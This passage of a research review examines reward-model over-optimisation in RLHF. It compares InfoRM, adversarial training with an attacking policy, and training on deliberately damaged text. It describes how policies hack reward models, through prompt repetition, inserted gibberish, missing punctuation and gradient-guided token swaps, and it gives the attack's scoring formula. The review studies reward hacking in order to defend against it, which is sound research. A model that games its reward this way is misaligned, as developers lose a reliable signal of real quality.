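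The only evidence about over-optimisation comes from best-of-n. With up to 405 responses per prompt (a KL divergence of 5 nats), an ordinary 2-billion-parameter reward model gave high scores to the responses it chose, but the gold model did not. The responses chosen by the new reward model kept a higher gold reward. The gold model was trained on the same collection of comparisons as the proxies, so it may share some of their errors. Best-of-n results have often predicted PPO results poorly, so this result can't replace the missing PPO curve.

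### A null result for information filtering

The same PPO test included InfoRM, a 2024 method that uses an information bottleneck to limit how much the reward model's internal summary can carry about a response. The model must therefore keep what best predicts people's choices and discard the rest, which ideally includes irrelevant details of style.

InfoRM did well on fixed pairs, scoring 83.9% on HHH-Alignment, slightly more than Duan and colleagues' own method. But under PPO, both policies finished about 0.1 points below their starting averages, and the first policy's trivia score fell slightly.

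This is weak evidence against information filtering. Duan and colleagues used InfoRM as a baseline for a competing method and don't report tuning PPO for it. Most of the other reward models barely raised the average for the first policy either, so the benchmarks or the training settings may have left little room for improvement. An average over benchmarks also can't show whether the policy was hacking its reward.

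### Training a second policy to find the faults

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, look for a reward model's faults before the main training run begins. In their controlled experiments, they start with two reward models that differ only in the order of their training data. One is the target and the other acts as a check. They then train an attacking policy on the reward

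target's score − c × checking model's score,

where c is between 8 and 12. This reward applies only if the target scores the response above its average for ordinary responses to that prompt. Any other response earns less. With c = 10, a response that gets 1 from the target and −2 from the checking model earns 21. One that gets 1 from both earns −9. The attacking policy therefore learns to write text that only the target rates highly.

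To turn these responses into training data, the researchers keep the ones with unusually large disagreement and pair each with an ordinary response to the same prompt. They automatically label the ordinary response as better. They then add about 1,000 such pairs to the original comparisons and train a new target from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

The method also exposed faults in leading public reward models. A 27-billion-parameter Skywork model gave high scores to answers that merely repeated the prompt. A 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model overrated long answers with gibberish in the middle, and a 340-billion-parameter one overrated answers without punctuation. Human judges agreed that the attacking response was worse in 100% of pairs for the Skywork model, 83% for the smaller Nemotron model and 79% for the larger one.

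Bukharin and colleagues tested the improved reward models with RLOO, not PPO. The reward models and the Llama policy they trained each had 8 billion parameters. In the first setting, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels and the gold reward, and each run was repeated with three seeds. With an ordinary reward model, the policy peaked after about 50 steps. Adversarial training gave a higher gold reward with very little hacking, but its best policy was only slightly better than the ordinary reward model's. Rubric Dropout had a similar effect in its largest medical run.

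In the second setting, the reward models learned from human preferences. Two language-model judges and the 70-billion-parameter reward model graded the policies on 128 held-out prompts. The policy with the adversarially trained reward model stayed better than the starting policy for two to three times as many steps, so adversarial training delayed reward hacking but did not eliminate it.

Two things weaken the result. Bukharin and colleagues compared the runs by training step and don't report the KL coefficient. If the new reward model also made the policy change more slowly, the decline would come later even if it began at the same KL divergence. One of the judges, Llama 405B, also had trouble recognising hacks. In the attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model, people found the attacking response worse in 83% of pairs, but Llama 405B found it worse in only 24%. Llama 405B could easily overrate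 a policy that had learned similar tricks.

The experiments also included two ensembles, one using the mean reward and the other subtracting the standard deviation from the mean. Adversarial training did at least as well as both in the first setting and was the most stable method in the second. A separate measurement suggests why penalising disagreement may not help much. Disagreement between two reward models had almost no correlation with the gold reward on ordinary responses (−0.05), but a correlation of −0.70 on responses from the attacking policy. A disagreement penalty would therefore add mostly noise early in training and become useful only after the policy had started to exploit a fault.

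RRM, a simpler method and a strong baseline, came closer to matching adversarial training, but its policies were less stable in the second setting. It adds pairs in which a response to the prompt competes with a response to some other prompt, which trains the reward model to take relevance into account. The two methods can be combined. RRM doesn't need an attacking policy, while adversarial training roughly tripled the total computation, from 224 to 672 GPU-hours.

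Using more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs made the final policy worse, which Bukharin and colleagues attribute to a lack of variety in the attacks. The attack also can't find responses that both reward models overrate. Wang and colleagues describe a similar risk in their survey of reward hacking. When policies and evaluators adapt to each other, they often develop shared blind spots instead of eliminating them. The attack's failure after two rounds is therefore evidence only about faults that this kind of attack can find.

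*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) combines adversarial training with rejection sampling (best-of-n) instead of PPO, aiming for a reward model that errs towards scoring too low. It describes instability as the main difficulty with adversarial training, because the policy has to adapt to a reward model that keeps changing.

### Training on deliberately damaged text

Adversarial examples don't have to come from a trained policy. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, damage existing responses and teach the reward model that damage should never raise a score. They introduce typing errors, swap words or insert an unrelated sentence. Whenever the damaged version scores higher, they add a penalty proportional to

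(score of damaged version − score of original)².

If the original scores 1.2 and the damaged version 1.5, the squared difference is 0.09. If the damaged version scores 1.0, there is no penalty. The method also makes small changes to the numbers that represent each token, chosen to increase the reward model's loss the most.

To test the result, Tamber and colleagues edited rejected responses for up to 512 steps, trying to make them outscore the chosen ones. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded against a 3-billion-parameter reward model, except for the last row, which shows how often an unrelated sentence raised the score of a good response.

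| Attack | Ordinary reward model | After combined training |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors and moved, repeated or deleted words | 93.3% | 62.7% |
| Token swaps guided by the reward model's gradients | 95.3% | 64.7% |
| Plausible swaps suggested by a language model | 99.3% | 97.0% |
| Inserted sentence | 2.33% | 0.03% |

The combined training didn't include the plausible swaps and helped least against them, though the attacks did need more edits to succeed. Average accuracy on two benchmarks fell from 63.3% to 62.9%, so a developer who chose by accuracy alone would have kept the ordinary reward model.

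Tamber and colleagues ran their policy experiments with REINFORCE++-baseline, which also has no value model. They trained 3-billion and 8-billion-parameter Llama policies, each with reward models of the same size, and tried KL penalties of 0.01 and 0.02. Before training, they used scores from the starting policy to put all the reward models on a common scale. Policies trained with the more robust reward models tended to have a lower KL divergence per token.

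Gemini 3 Flash then compared the 8-billion-parameter policies on 1,774 prompts from two outside benchmarks. With the weaker KL penalty, it preferred the policy trained with the moderately robust reward model in 46.3% of comparisons and the policy trained with the ordinary one in 42.6%. With the stronger penalty, the figures were 46.1% and 39.9%. Both differences were statistically significant, but the test accounted only for variation between prompts, not between training runs. Stronger adversarial training brought no further significant gain.

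Tamber and colleagues interpret better answers at a lower KL divergence as a sign of less hacking. Their results make it unlikely that the robust reward model improved quality only by holding the policy back, which would have helped if the ordinary run had gone past its peak. With the ordinary reward model, the weaker penalty produced a policy with a larger lead over the starting version than the stronger penalty did (0.29 against 0.21 on the judge's scale). More movement was apparently still helping, so the ordinary run had probably not reached its peak. The experiment therefore suggests that the robust reward model gives better guidance in ordinary training, but it can't show what happens during over-optimisation, because there was no sign of a decline.

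### How the tests compare

A dash in this table means that the paper's account of the policy test doesn't give the information.

| | Ensembles | GRM | Bayesian non-negative | Attacking policy | Damaged text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | PPO | PPO | PPO | RLOO | REINFORCE++-baseline |
| Starting policy | 1.4 billion | 2 billion | Two of 8 billion | 8 billion | 3 and 8 billion |
| Proxy reward models | Five of 44 million in the main test | 2 and 7 billion | 8 billion | 8 billion | 3 and 8 billion |
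| Gold reward model | 7 billion | 7 billion | None under PPO | 70 billion | None |
| Training length | 3,000 steps | One pass, 20,000 examples | One pass, 20,000 prompts | About three times the baseline's best | – |
| KL penalty | None to 0.2 | None | – | Used, size not given | 0.01 and 0.02 |
| Seeds | Three in the main test, otherwise one | – | – | Three with the gold model | – |
| Less hacking at matched KL? | Curves use KL, but the stated gains are for final policies | – | – | –, compared by step | Not tested, KL was lower |
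| Trained past the baseline's peak? | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Probably not |
| Independent judge or humans? | No | No | Yes, but only against the starting policy | Language models | Language model |
| New prompts? | Same dataset | Held out, same dataset | Outside benchmarks | Held out, same dataset | Outside benchmarks |
| Effect on the decline | Smaller, and absent with a small KL penalty | None seen in one pass | Not measured | Two to three times later | Not measured |

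The tests that track a decline use held-out prompts from the same source, while those with outside benchmarks don't show a decline. No PPO test runs past the baseline's peak and also uses an independent judge. A researcher could fill this gap with existing methods by saving checkpoints from the GRM or ensemble runs and having people or an unrelated judge compare them on prompts from another source.

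In a short run, a reward model that only delays the decline can look the same as one that prevents it. In the earlier two-model example, a researcher who stopped both runs at 60 nats would find model A past its peak and model B still improving. B would seem to prevent the decline, although a longer run would show it.

GRM's PPO curves show that it outlasted the other reward models over one pass, but not whether its gold reward would eventually fall. Extending the run until it fell would measure how long GRM delays the decline. Theory can't yet replace that measurement, since Liu and colleagues say that one of the field's most important open problems is to identify the conditions under which optimising a proxy remains safe.
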